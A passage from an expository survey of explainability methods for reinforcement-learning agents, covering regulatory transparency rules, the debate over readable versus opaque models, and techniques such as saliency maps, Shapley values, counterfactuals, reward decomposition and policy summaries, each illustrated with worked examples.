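Medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. It advises manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. The principles aren't binding, and they allow for cases where a manufacturer may be unable to explain the logic.

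American law gives manufacturers another reason to explain their software's recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, provided that (among other conditions) the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. An explanation can therefore spare a product the review in which regulators would have asked for proof that it works. This makes sense if the clinician can check the reasoning, but an explanation that is only persuasive leaves the patient without either the regulators' review or an effective check by the clinician.

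The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance separates the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that engineers, regulators and accident investigators need before or after operation. This is close to the division by purpose above, but the guidance covers systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

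| Text | Who receives the explanation | Status | Main point left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 | How much transparency is enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people supervising it | Same dates | How to show that they interpret the output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Since August 2026 | What makes an explanation clear and meaningful |
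| Medical device principles | Mainly clinicians and patients | Voluntary | When a manufacturer may leave out the logic |
| EASA guidance | Users, engineers, regulators and investigators | Not binding | What to require of reinforcement learning |

None of these texts requires a readable policy or sets a minimum level of faithfulness for explanations. A provider could try to comply by offering post-hoc explanations of a neural network, and standards bodies, regulators and courts would decide whether those explanations were good enough.

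### Must a high-stakes policy be readable?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that post-hoc explanations are not good enough. Her argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) runs roughly as follows:

1. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.
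2. If an explanation is sometimes wrong, people can't rely on it, and so they can't rely on it to judge the model either.
3. In many high-stakes problems, a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, especially if the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of previous arrests.
4. So nobody should use an opaque model for such a decision if a readable one performs equally well.

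The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests, because it applies only where a readable model of equal performance exists.

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from medical practice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues:

1. Medicine often lacks a correct account of why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism.
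2. Well-designed studies can show that a treatment works without such an account.
3. If the most accurate system is opaque, insisting on a less accurate one that people can explain will harm patients.
4. So regulators should demand proof of performance for a specific use, and not an explanation.

Medicine also shows that a good explanation can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to predict sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large randomised trial found that patients who took the drugs were more likely to die than those who did not.

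In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reach a conclusion similar to London's, but their reasons concern the explanations themselves. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing what the model found there, and doctors tend to assume it found whatever seems sensible to them. The three therefore recommend thorough validation over explanations of individual decisions. They still consider explanation methods useful for developers looking for faults and auditors examining a system as a whole.

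Rudin and Ghassemi's team agree that post-hoc explanations are a poor basis for individual decisions. They disagree about what to do instead, and that disagreement depends largely on Rudin's third premise. Her best evidence comes from single predictions based on a few meaningful inputs. Controlling a vehicle from camera images is much harder, and a readable policy that does it as well as an opaque one may not exist.

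A readable policy can also be wrong. Anyone can look up what the AI Clinician would do in each of its states, although a state that stands for a cluster of measurements is hard to describe. Being able to look up its choices didn't remove the risk of hidden confounding. Rudin's side can fairly reply that people find errors more easily in a policy they can examine. Jeter and colleagues, for example, found a case of untreated low blood pressure in their own version of the AI Clinician.

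The main difficulty with London's argument is that it requires proof most treatment policies lack. Aspirin has been tested in many randomised trials, whereas the only evidence for most of these policies is estimates from old records. His standard is therefore no easier to meet than Rudin's, and the AI Clinician does not yet meet it. Even a successful trial shows only that a policy works on average. An investigator can't learn from it why one patient died, and it gives that patient's family no reason they can challenge. The case for putting performance ahead of explanation is strongest for approving a system and much weaker for tracing failures and answering to the people affected.

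### Acting where nobody has tested the policy

Proof of performance covers only the conditions tested. Suppose a car makes 3,000 test turns without a collision. If later turns are like the test turns, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the collision rate is below about 0.1 percent. But if none of the test turns were in snow, she can't infer that limit for snow. London's conclusion includes this restriction, since he asks for proof for a specific use.

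Keeping a policy within tested conditions is harder when it makes a sequence of decisions, because its actions affect which situations it encounters next. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a situation that no test covered, the chance of staying within tested conditions for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Post-hoc explanations don't solve this problem. Engineers may find that a decision tree used to explain a network agrees with it in 99 percent of the situations they tested, but they still won't know whether the two agree in other situations.

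A readable policy lets an engineer work out how the car would behave in some conditions without testing it in them. The readable rule for the blocked crossing makes the car creep if it sees less than 40 metres of road and otherwise wait for a four-second gap. In thick fog, the car would never see 40 metres of road, so it would keep creeping until it was in the path of the traffic. The engineer still has to think of fog, and she needs a test or a good model of how the car moves to find out whether four seconds is long enough on ice.

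Another precaution is a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and hands control to a person or a simpler controller. It can respond to fog, which changes the camera image, but not to a hidden change that leaves the agent's input looking normal, such as worn tyres on a car waiting to turn.

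## Explaining one action by its inputs and its alternatives

Most methods for explaining a single action automate the engineer's test from the first section. They change part of the input, run the policy again and check whether the action changes. The methods differ mainly in what they change and how they measure the effect.

### Blurring parts of the picture

A *saliency map* is a copy of the agent's input in which colour marks the parts that most influenced its output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Atari games. Their program blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network on the altered frame and compares the outputs:

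S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here I is the original frame and I′ is the same frame with a blur centred on pixel (i, j). The team chose a blur because a plain grey square would add edges that the network might react to. The symbol π stands for the scores the network gives the possible actions before it converts them into probabilities. The program repeats the calculation for every fifth pixel across and down, so a frame of 80 by 80 pixels takes 256 runs. A second map uses the change in the value estimate V instead of the action scores.

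To test the saliency maps, the researchers trained some agents to rely on planted hints. The researchers encoded an expert agent's chosen action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of the screen and trained new agents to predict that action. Control agents got random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. This is good evidence because the researchers knew in advance which agents had useful hints, but it is an easy case, with one strong cue in a fixed place.

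### Effects on the chosen action only

A change to the input can affect the network's output in ways that have little to do with the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives an example from chess. White traps Black's queen and rook by moving a bishop, which is safe because a knight protects it. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so a map based on changes in value highlights the queen, although it has no part in the trap. Removing one of Black's pawns improves a different bishop move, so a map based on changes in the whole policy highlights that pawn.

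Their method, SARFA, tries to keep only effects that are *specific* to the chosen action and *relevant* to it. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, so that â, the chosen action, has the share

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

The program then removes a piece to get an altered state s′ and calculates how much this share falls: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If every move becomes worse by the same amount, Δp is zero.

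To check relevance, the program leaves out the chosen action and calculates the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the change. It measures the difference between these two sets of shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if they are identical. It converts D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), and combines the two numbers:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. The following Q-values are invented, but they follow the pattern in the chess example:

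| Piece removed | Q of the trapping move | Q of the other bishop move | Q of a third move | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 | 2 | – | – | – |
| White queen | 2 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Black pawn | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| White knight | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 |

If the program had measured only the fall in the trapping move's own Q-value, the queen would have scored 2 and the pawn 0.

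Whether the pawn should count depends on the question. It doesn't help the trapping move work, but it is part of why the other bishop move wasn't chosen. SARFA is therefore better suited to explaining what supports an action than what ruled out an alternative.

Puri and colleagues also asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA's scores matched their choices at 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Its maps also helped players solve puzzles. But Stockfish, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, chose the moves, and a piece that looks important to an expert may not have determined the program's choice, so agreement with experts is better evidence that an explanation is convincing than that it is faithful.

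The paper lists several limits of SARFA. The method removes pieces but never adds any, so it can't show that an empty square mattered. It can also create impossible positions, such as a chessboard without a king or a game of Pong without a paddle, unless the designer forbids them. It also changes only one feature at a time. If two pieces guard a bishop and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

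### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* handles such cases by testing every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 in cooperative game theory as a way to divide a payoff among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law but none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit despite the difference in size.

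For a policy, the players are the input features. Let F be the set of all n features, and let v(C) be the policy's output when only the features in the set C are known. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of features that doesn't include i. The last bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the features already known. The factorials make the whole sum an average over every order in which the features could become known.

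This is the only rule that meets the following conditions:

- The credits add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Features that always have the same effect get the same credit.
- A feature that never has any effect gets none.
- For a weighted mixture of two policies, the credits are the same mixture of the separate credits.

Beechey and colleagues give an example with two features. A car follows road signs, each with an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second it points left and gives 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. With no information about the sign, the best guess is that the car turns right half the time, so v(∅) = 0.5. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so v is 1 if one or both are known. The arrow's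 credit for the right turn at the first junction is

φ(arrow) = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The first term covers the order in which the arrow becomes known first and raises the probability from 0.5 to 1. The second covers the order in which the distance becomes known first, and the arrow then adds nothing. The distance also gets 0.25, so the two inputs together account for the whole rise of 0.5.

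This result can mislead if the car's program reads only the arrow. The distance still gets half the credit, because "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow on this route. An engineer could avoid this by filling in the unknown feature at random, regardless of the known one, which would give the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0. But she would then be running the policy on signs the car never encounters, such as a right arrow with 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first approach, partly because neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some extent. It works well for finding out what information predicts the action, but the random version is better for finding out which inputs the program reads.

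### Action, return and prediction

The same calculation can explain the car's action, the return it gets or someone's estimate of that return. Beechey and colleagues show that these explanations differ. In their example, the car loses 1 point for each action and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to an equally short route. Turning right at the second would take the car off the map, for a return of −1.

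| What the credit explains | First junction: without the sign → with it | Credit for each feature | Second junction: without the sign → with it | Credit for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.5 → 1 | +0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | +0.25 |
| Return the car gets | 8 → 8 | 0 | 4 → 9 | +2.5 |
| Estimate of that return | 8.5 → 8 | −0.25 | 8.5 → 9 | +0.25 |

At the first junction the sign determines the car's action but makes no difference to its return, because both routes are equally good. At the second, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn the wrong way half the time and get an average return of 4. The last row gives an observer's estimate of how well the car will do. Reading the first sign lowers this estimate slightly, because it reveals that the car still has some way to go.

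Confusing these questions can hide the important inputs. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws. The value estimate is zero in every position, so no square gets any credit, even when the opponent is about to complete a line. Explaining the actual return instead gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to the value function. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, points out that this doesn't explain an agent's behaviour or its performance.

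The team also warns against reading the credits as causes. It had misread some itself in the 2023 paper, where it accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi simulation. An engineer also can't get an overview of the policy by averaging the credits over all the states the agent visits. A feature's average credit for an action's probability is always zero, because the credits measure departures from the average over those same states.

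The other difficulty is the amount of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ combinations. The largest example in the 2025 paper is a version of Minesweeper with 16 squares, which has 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states. The team describes it as close to the limit for exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one network to estimate the policy's output when features are missing and another to estimate the credits directly. They prove that the estimates are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. In practice, training may not find that solution, so an engineer who uses the estimates to understand the policy has to trust two more networks.

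### The smallest change that would change the action

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a situation, as similar as possible to the real one, in which the agent would have acted differently. In symbols, it is the state s′ that minimises the distance d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) ≠ π(s). If someone asks about a particular alternative action a′, the condition becomes π(s′) = a′, and the result is a contrastive explanation.

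The readable rule for the blocked crossing has thresholds of 40 metres of visible road and four seconds to the nearest car. Suppose the car creeps with 35 metres of road visible and the nearest other car three seconds away. It would have waited if five more metres of road had been visible. It would have gone if the nearest car had also been more than a second further away. The explanation for creeping therefore depends on whether the alternative is waiting or going.

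The answer also depends on how the designer measures the distance between inputs. If the car can see 50 metres and the nearest other car is 3.5 seconds away, it waits. It would have gone if the other car had been slightly more than half a second further away, or crept forward if it could see slightly more than 10 metres less. The policy does not determine which change is smaller.

An engineer can see such thresholds directly in a readable rule. For a neural network with a few numerical inputs, a program can search for them by trying small changes to the inputs first and then larger ones. Images are harder, because the smallest change that alters the action may be noise that no person would notice. Olson and colleagues therefore trained a generative network to create Atari screens on which the agent would choose a different action. According to Saulières, counterfactual methods are still under-represented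 in research on explaining reinforcement learning.

A realistic picture can still show a state the agent could never reach. Some of these states break the rules of the environment, like the chessboard without a king. Others are possible, but the agent never reaches them under its policy. For example, a car that always slows down before a junction will never be at the stop line at 50 kilometres an hour. The network was not trained on such states, so its actions there may be arbitrary and reveal little about why it acts as it does elsewhere.

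The problem is worse when features depend on each other. A doctor might be told, "With a blood pressure of 70 instead of 55, the policy would not have recommended a vasopressor." A patient with the higher pressure would probably also have had a different heart rate and laboratory results, and may have reached that pressure only because of an earlier dose. The explanation can therefore describe the network accurately but not match any patient the doctor will meet.

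### Testing stories about saliency maps

Changing the game itself and having it render the new screen can produce more realistic alternatives. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used this method to test claims that researchers had based on saliency maps. They first searched 90 papers and found 46 such claims in 11 of them. Researchers had used a map to explain the agent's behaviour in 40 of the claims, but only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

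They then trained agents on two Atari games, using versions in which the researchers could move objects and change the score. They rewrote three popular kinds of interpretation as claims that an experiment could contradict, and tested each with three types of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through one side. Greydanus and colleagues saw the tunnel area light up in their saliency maps while the agent was digging. If it lights up because the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright area should move when the tunnel does. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored the screen, but the saliency pattern did not move with the tunnel.

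The second game was Amidar, in which the player travels along a grid of paths and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as bright in the saliency maps as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position along a familiar route. The team fixed the score, randomised it, repeatedly reset it to zero or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27.

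The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. When the team moved enemies closer or further away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04 for all five enemies.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. The experiments support this, although, as with the heat maps of X-rays, the maps may have correctly marked the pixels that mattered while people misread the reason. The Breakout agent may have learned about tunnels in only one place, and the test measured whether the saliency moved, not where the agent aimed the ball. In Amidar, the score never counts down in normal play, so the agent may have lost some of the reward because the screen was unfamiliar. The evidence comes from two games and one type of agent, which they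 chose arbitrarily because they were testing a method of explanation.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on four Atari games to test whether their saliency maps match the network. One test scrambles the network's parameters. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned and can't be explaining the policy. The other test removes the parts of the input that the map marks as important and measures how much the output changes. They found that the best method depends on the situation. Even if a method passed both tests, people could still draw the wrong conclusion about tunnels from its maps.

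Beechey and colleagues take up the same warning in their 2025 paper. In Minesweeper, some unopened squares that contained mines had negative credit for the return. One possible reason was that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it. The team tested this explanation by calculating each square's credit for the probability of opening that square, and the credit was positive, as expected. This is better than accepting the first plausible explanation, but it checks one set of Shapley values against another. Changing the board and watching the agent play would be a more independent test.

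### What the action is for, and what the agent remembers

All these methods relate an action to the inputs at one moment, so they leave out what the action is for, a limit that Baier and colleagues describe for feature attribution. The Shapley value for the return comes closest to showing this purpose, since it measures how much a piece of information contributes to the return. But a credit of 2.5 for a road sign doesn't show that the car would have driven off the map without it.

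Greydanus and colleagues ran into this limit when they examined an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. Its saliency maps showed that it wasn't tracking the ghosts, which catch the player, but couldn't show why. The team found a likely reason when they looked at the rewards. The agent received no direct penalty for being caught, so it had little incentive to learn to avoid the ghosts.

These maps can also miss information the agent remembers from earlier frames. The agents in that study had recurrent networks, but the program blurred only the current frame. In Pong, the map sometimes highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, even when the ball was approaching. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball's path is predictable, so the agent hardly needs to see it in every frame. If the agent had worked out the path from earlier frames, the ball could be essential to its decision and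 still be missing from the map. Similarly, a map of the car's current camera image cannot highlight a van that disappeared behind the trucks two seconds ago.

The team also shrank the contents of the agent's memory by 1 percent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also doesn't identify which earlier frame put the important information into memory.

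An engineer could also blur patches in earlier frames and run the network forward from each altered frame. For the van, she would need 11 frames, or 2,816 altered versions instead of 256. The computation for Shapley values grows much faster, because two features have 4 combinations at one step but more than 4 million over 11 steps. Atrey and colleagues point out that experiments that change the game repeatedly are also harder to interpret, because a recurrent agent's memory may still hold information about the previous change when the next one occurs.

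## Explaining an action by the future the agent expects

An engineer can begin to explain an action with the agent's action values, which estimate the return it expects from each action. Q(s, a) combines all the expected future rewards into one number, so a value of 1.5 could mean a slow, safe crossing or a quick one with a real chance of a crash. Some methods split that number into parts, and others predict future situations instead of rewards. The methods also differ in whether the forecast comes from the network that chooses the actions or from a second model trained to describe that network.

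### Splitting the value by kind of reward

In *reward decomposition*, the designer keeps the different kinds of reward separate instead of adding them up. The agent learns an action value for each kind c, and the value of the action is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Suppose the car at the blocked crossing receives rewards for progress and penalties for collisions, and has learned these values:

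| Action | Progress | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | +6 | −5 | 1 |
| Wait | +2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Wait minus go | −4 | +4.5 | +0.5 |

The car waits because, as the last row shows, waiting gives up 4 points of progress but avoids 4.5 points of collision risk. Researchers had already split rewards in this way to speed up learning, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues used the split to explain actions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), and drew the equivalent of the last row as a bar chart. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a real example from the Atari game Gopher. The agent preferred moving left to moving left while firing, with a difference of +0.396 for the gopher part of the reward and −0.047 for the ground part.

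The split also shows how close a decision was. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of parts, the action value is the same weighted sum of the parts' values. An engineer can therefore recalculate the car's choice with a different weight on collisions. If she lowers that weight by more than about 11 percent, going has the higher value. This holds only for the car's current policy, because retraining with the new weight would change its later actions and therefore all four values.

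Some reward functions have many parts. The one for the video game Dota 2 has more than ten, and a chart with that many bars is hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore pick out a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Suppose the car's designer had used five kinds of reward and that waiting, compared with going, scores +3 for collision risk, +1.2 for comfort, +0.2 for fuel, −3.5 for progress and −0.4 for holding up traffic. The drawbacks add up to 3.9. Collision risk alone doesn't outweigh them, but collision risk and comfort together come to 4.2, so the explanation includes both. It also includes the fewest drawbacks that show why comfort was necessary. Without comfort the advantage would be 3, and the loss of progress alone is larger than that, so progress is the only drawback included. The three remaining bars show that waiting is safer and more comfortable, and that this outweighs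 the lost progress.

The bars' accuracy depends on how the parts are trained. An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each part as if the agent would afterwards do whatever is best for that part alone. In the car's case, the progress part would be trained as if the car goes (+6) and the collision part as if it waits (−0.5). The sum is 5.5, although no action is worth more than 1.5. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this kind of error in a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. An HRA agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. Its bars showed that it predicted extra gold for every action except the one that would have collected the treasure. The team's own method trains every part on the next action with the highest total. Their proof that the parts then converge to the correct values covers agents that store a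 separate value for each state and action, but not neural networks.

Good performance doesn't rule out this fault, since Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that the parts can misrepresent the policy even when their sum produces good actions. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that, in a driving simulation, HRA learned about as well as training without splitting the reward. That result is weaker evidence that the bars are accurate than that the agent drives well.

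The most interesting result in the 2019 paper comes from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a rocket's engines to land it. The agent gets 100 points for a safe landing and loses 100 for a crash. It also gets *shaping rewards*, extra points that designers add to guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The agent consistently landed safely, but the bars showed that the shaping rewards accounted for almost all of its preferences, even just above the pad. The team took this as a warning that the agent was pursuing the shaping rewards more than a safe landing. But the bars could look like this even if the agent had learned a great deal about crashing. An action value assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after the first action, and a competent lander can skip one burn and still land, so the crash bar would hardly differ between two actions.

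Splitting the value also exposed an error that a single total would have hidden. In the HRA lander, some kinds of reward that could only be penalties had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the program that adjusts the network's parameters. It had produced small positive values early on, and later training amplified them.

When an agent chooses actions by summing its value estimates for each part of the reward, the bars show the forecast it acted on, but the designer has to split the reward before training. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves the trained policy unchanged and trains separate critics to estimate its future reward and future safety violations. This works for any fixed policy, including one that chooses actions without calculating values. However, such a policy may not have used anything like the critic's risk estimate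 when it chose to wait, so the critic can show that going tends to end in collisions, but not that the policy waited for that reason. The estimates are also rough, with reported errors in estimated risk of up to about a third.

### Splitting the value by time

The same number can hide when rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. One leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, the other to four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the forecasts are:

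| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the chest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down, to the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner on the lower route, which makes its discounted total slightly higher. The totals alone don't show that the difference comes from timing.

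To produce such a list, the network needs more outputs. For each action, it predicts the reward at each of the next N steps, plus one number for all later rewards. The first prediction is trained to match the reward the agent has just received. Each later one is trained to match the discounted prediction one place earlier in the next step's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away then. In experiments, training on the total alone didn't produce the right list, presumably because many lists have the same total.

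Towers and colleagues retrained finished Atari agents to predict lists of expected future rewards. With 25 steps, the retrained agents scored 399 in Breakout, 1,444 in Space Invaders and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 387, 1,324 and 2,433 for the originals. Training ran about 10 percent slower. The forecast describes what the retrained agent expects, and that agent picks the action with the highest total, so an operator who wants the agent's own forecast has to deploy the retrained version.

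The user sees a graph of expected rewards over the next 40 steps. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent expected to hit something every eight or nine steps. It predicted rewards at steps 6 and 15 with confidence, but its forecast for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40. These games give the agent 0 or 1 point at each step, so an expected reward of 0.5 means a 50 percent chance of a point. Two neighbouring steps at 0.5 are ambiguous because they could mean one certain reward with uncertain timing or two separate possible rewards, with a chance that neither arrives.

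A user can also compare the graphs for two actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the forecasts for firing now and doing nothing differed only in whether a reward came a little sooner or later, and were the same after that. If the agent had done nothing, it would probably have fired a moment later. A user who saw only that firing had the higher value might have thought the choice mattered much more.

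Towers and colleagues also made saliency maps for individual future rewards. In Breakout, the map for the next step highlighted the ball, and the map for 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. This fits how the game works, but so did the explanation about tunnels, which Atrey and colleagues tested and failed to confirm. Nobody has tested this newer explanation by moving the bricks.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines both splits, so that the user can see which kind of reward the agent expects at which step. It can also forecast events instead of rewards. With invented figures that match the totals above, the car's forecast might look like this:

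| Action and part | Next second | The second after | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: progress | +2 | +4 | 0 | +6 |
| Go: collision risk | −1 | −4 | 0 | −5 |
| Wait: progress | 0 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Wait: collision risk | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If the car goes now, most of the danger comes in the second after next, when it would be crossing the hidden lane. The car still expects to make some progress later if it waits, at a much lower risk.

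All these forecasts can faithfully show what the agent expects and still be wrong about what will happen. Exposing such errors is one of their better uses. For the heating agent in Darmstadt, a forecast split by cost and time could have shown whether the agent predicted unusually high costs for the unit it never turned on, and engineers could have compared that prediction with the plant's real bills.

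### Causal models of the environment

A forecast in points means little to someone who doesn't know how the designer awarded them. A *causal model*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, explains an action by what it changes. For the car, arrows might lead from creeping forward to the length of visible road, then to the chance of noticing an approaching vehicle, and then to the risk of a collision. If a passenger asks why the car crept instead of waiting, a program can follow the arrows and answer that creeping reveals more of the road, which makes a collision less likely.

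Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, explained an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II in this way. According to Towers and colleagues, the method produces written answers about why the agent did or did not take an action, but it needs a causal diagram that people have built by hand. A program can estimate the strength of each arrow in the diagram from recorded games, but the answers can't include a cause that is missing from it, such as brake wear if nobody drew an arrow for it.

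A second model, separate from the agent, makes the forecast. The agent may never have explicitly represented the length of visible road, and may have crept forward because creeping past trucks had earned reward in training. The diagram would then correctly explain why creeping forward is a good idea, but not why the network chose to do it.

### What would have made the agent act differently

Some agents learn to predict their surroundings during training. DreamerV3, a widely used system, learns a *world model* that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, and trains its policy largely on these predictions. An engineer can use the same model to see what would probably have followed from a different action.

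Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, argue that this isn't what a user most needs. Someone who wanted the robot to turn left already has a good idea of what turning left would have led to. She wants to know why it didn't turn left, and if she can't retrain the robot, what she could change in the room so that it does next time. The team therefore adds a *reverse* world model, which predicts the previous situation from an action and its result. An explanation takes three steps:

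1. The user names the action she wanted.
2. The forward model predicts the situation that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model works back from there to a situation in which the agent would have been likely to take it.

The reverse model trains on the same recordings as the forward model, but in reverse order and without the rewards. Each model has 25 million parameters.

The team tried this on agents that make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a simple two-dimensional world. To get failures to explain, they deliberately trained brittle agents, each in a kitchen that never changed, and then removed, moved or blocked an object. The user sees snapshots of the failed attempt, each next to a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to find. If someone has moved the stove, the picture can show it in its old place. In a user study, these pictures helped people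 work out what had changed.

The forward model belongs to the agent in the sense that the policy was trained on its predictions. The reverse model is used only for explanation. It learns which situations preceded an action in the agent's experience, but its training doesn't check its output against the policy. An engineer would therefore have to run the policy on the generated situation to confirm that it would choose the other action. Singh and colleagues also caution that both models depend on what the agent experienced in training. The models are least reliable for situations the agent seldom visited, and an unusual failure is likely to involve one of those.

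### Showing the agent in selected situations

Explanations of single decisions don't show the whole policy, and few people will watch a thousand hours of driving to see it. A *policy summary* is a short selection of clips of the agent's behaviour. Saulières counts 29 papers on various kinds of summary, of which 13 present sequences of behaviour and 8 present single critical states.

The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS (Amir and Amir, 2018), scores each situation by the gap between the best and the worst action value:

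I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS picks situations with high importance scores and shows each with a few moments before and after. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, picks more varied situations. Neither requires extra training if the agent learns action values. The clips show what the agent did but not why, so *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* adds reward bars to help explain its choices.

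The two moments at the crossing with identical camera images show how the score works. The values for going come from the earlier formula, 1 − 11b, where b is the chance of a hidden car. The other values are invented.

| Moment | Creep | Wait | Go | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A van is probably behind the trucks | 0.3 | 0.2 | −5.6 | 5.9 |
| Nothing has passed for a minute | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

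A summary would show the first moment, when the car sensibly holds back, and leave out the second. If the car habitually hesitated at empty roads, the summary would never show it, because each hesitation would lose only a fraction of a point.

The more serious problem is that the score relies on the agent's own estimates. The memoryless car that met the van in one case out of 20 learned to go every time. Its average estimate is about 0.46 for going and 0.3 for waiting, so the importance of the first moment falls from 5.9 to about 0.17, and the summary leaves out the moment when the car pulls out in front of the van. A viewer sees how the agent handles the dangers it has learned to recognise, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

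The score can also be high when the right action is obvious. On a motorway, swerving into the barrier is always disastrous, so the gap between the best and worst actions is large at almost every moment.

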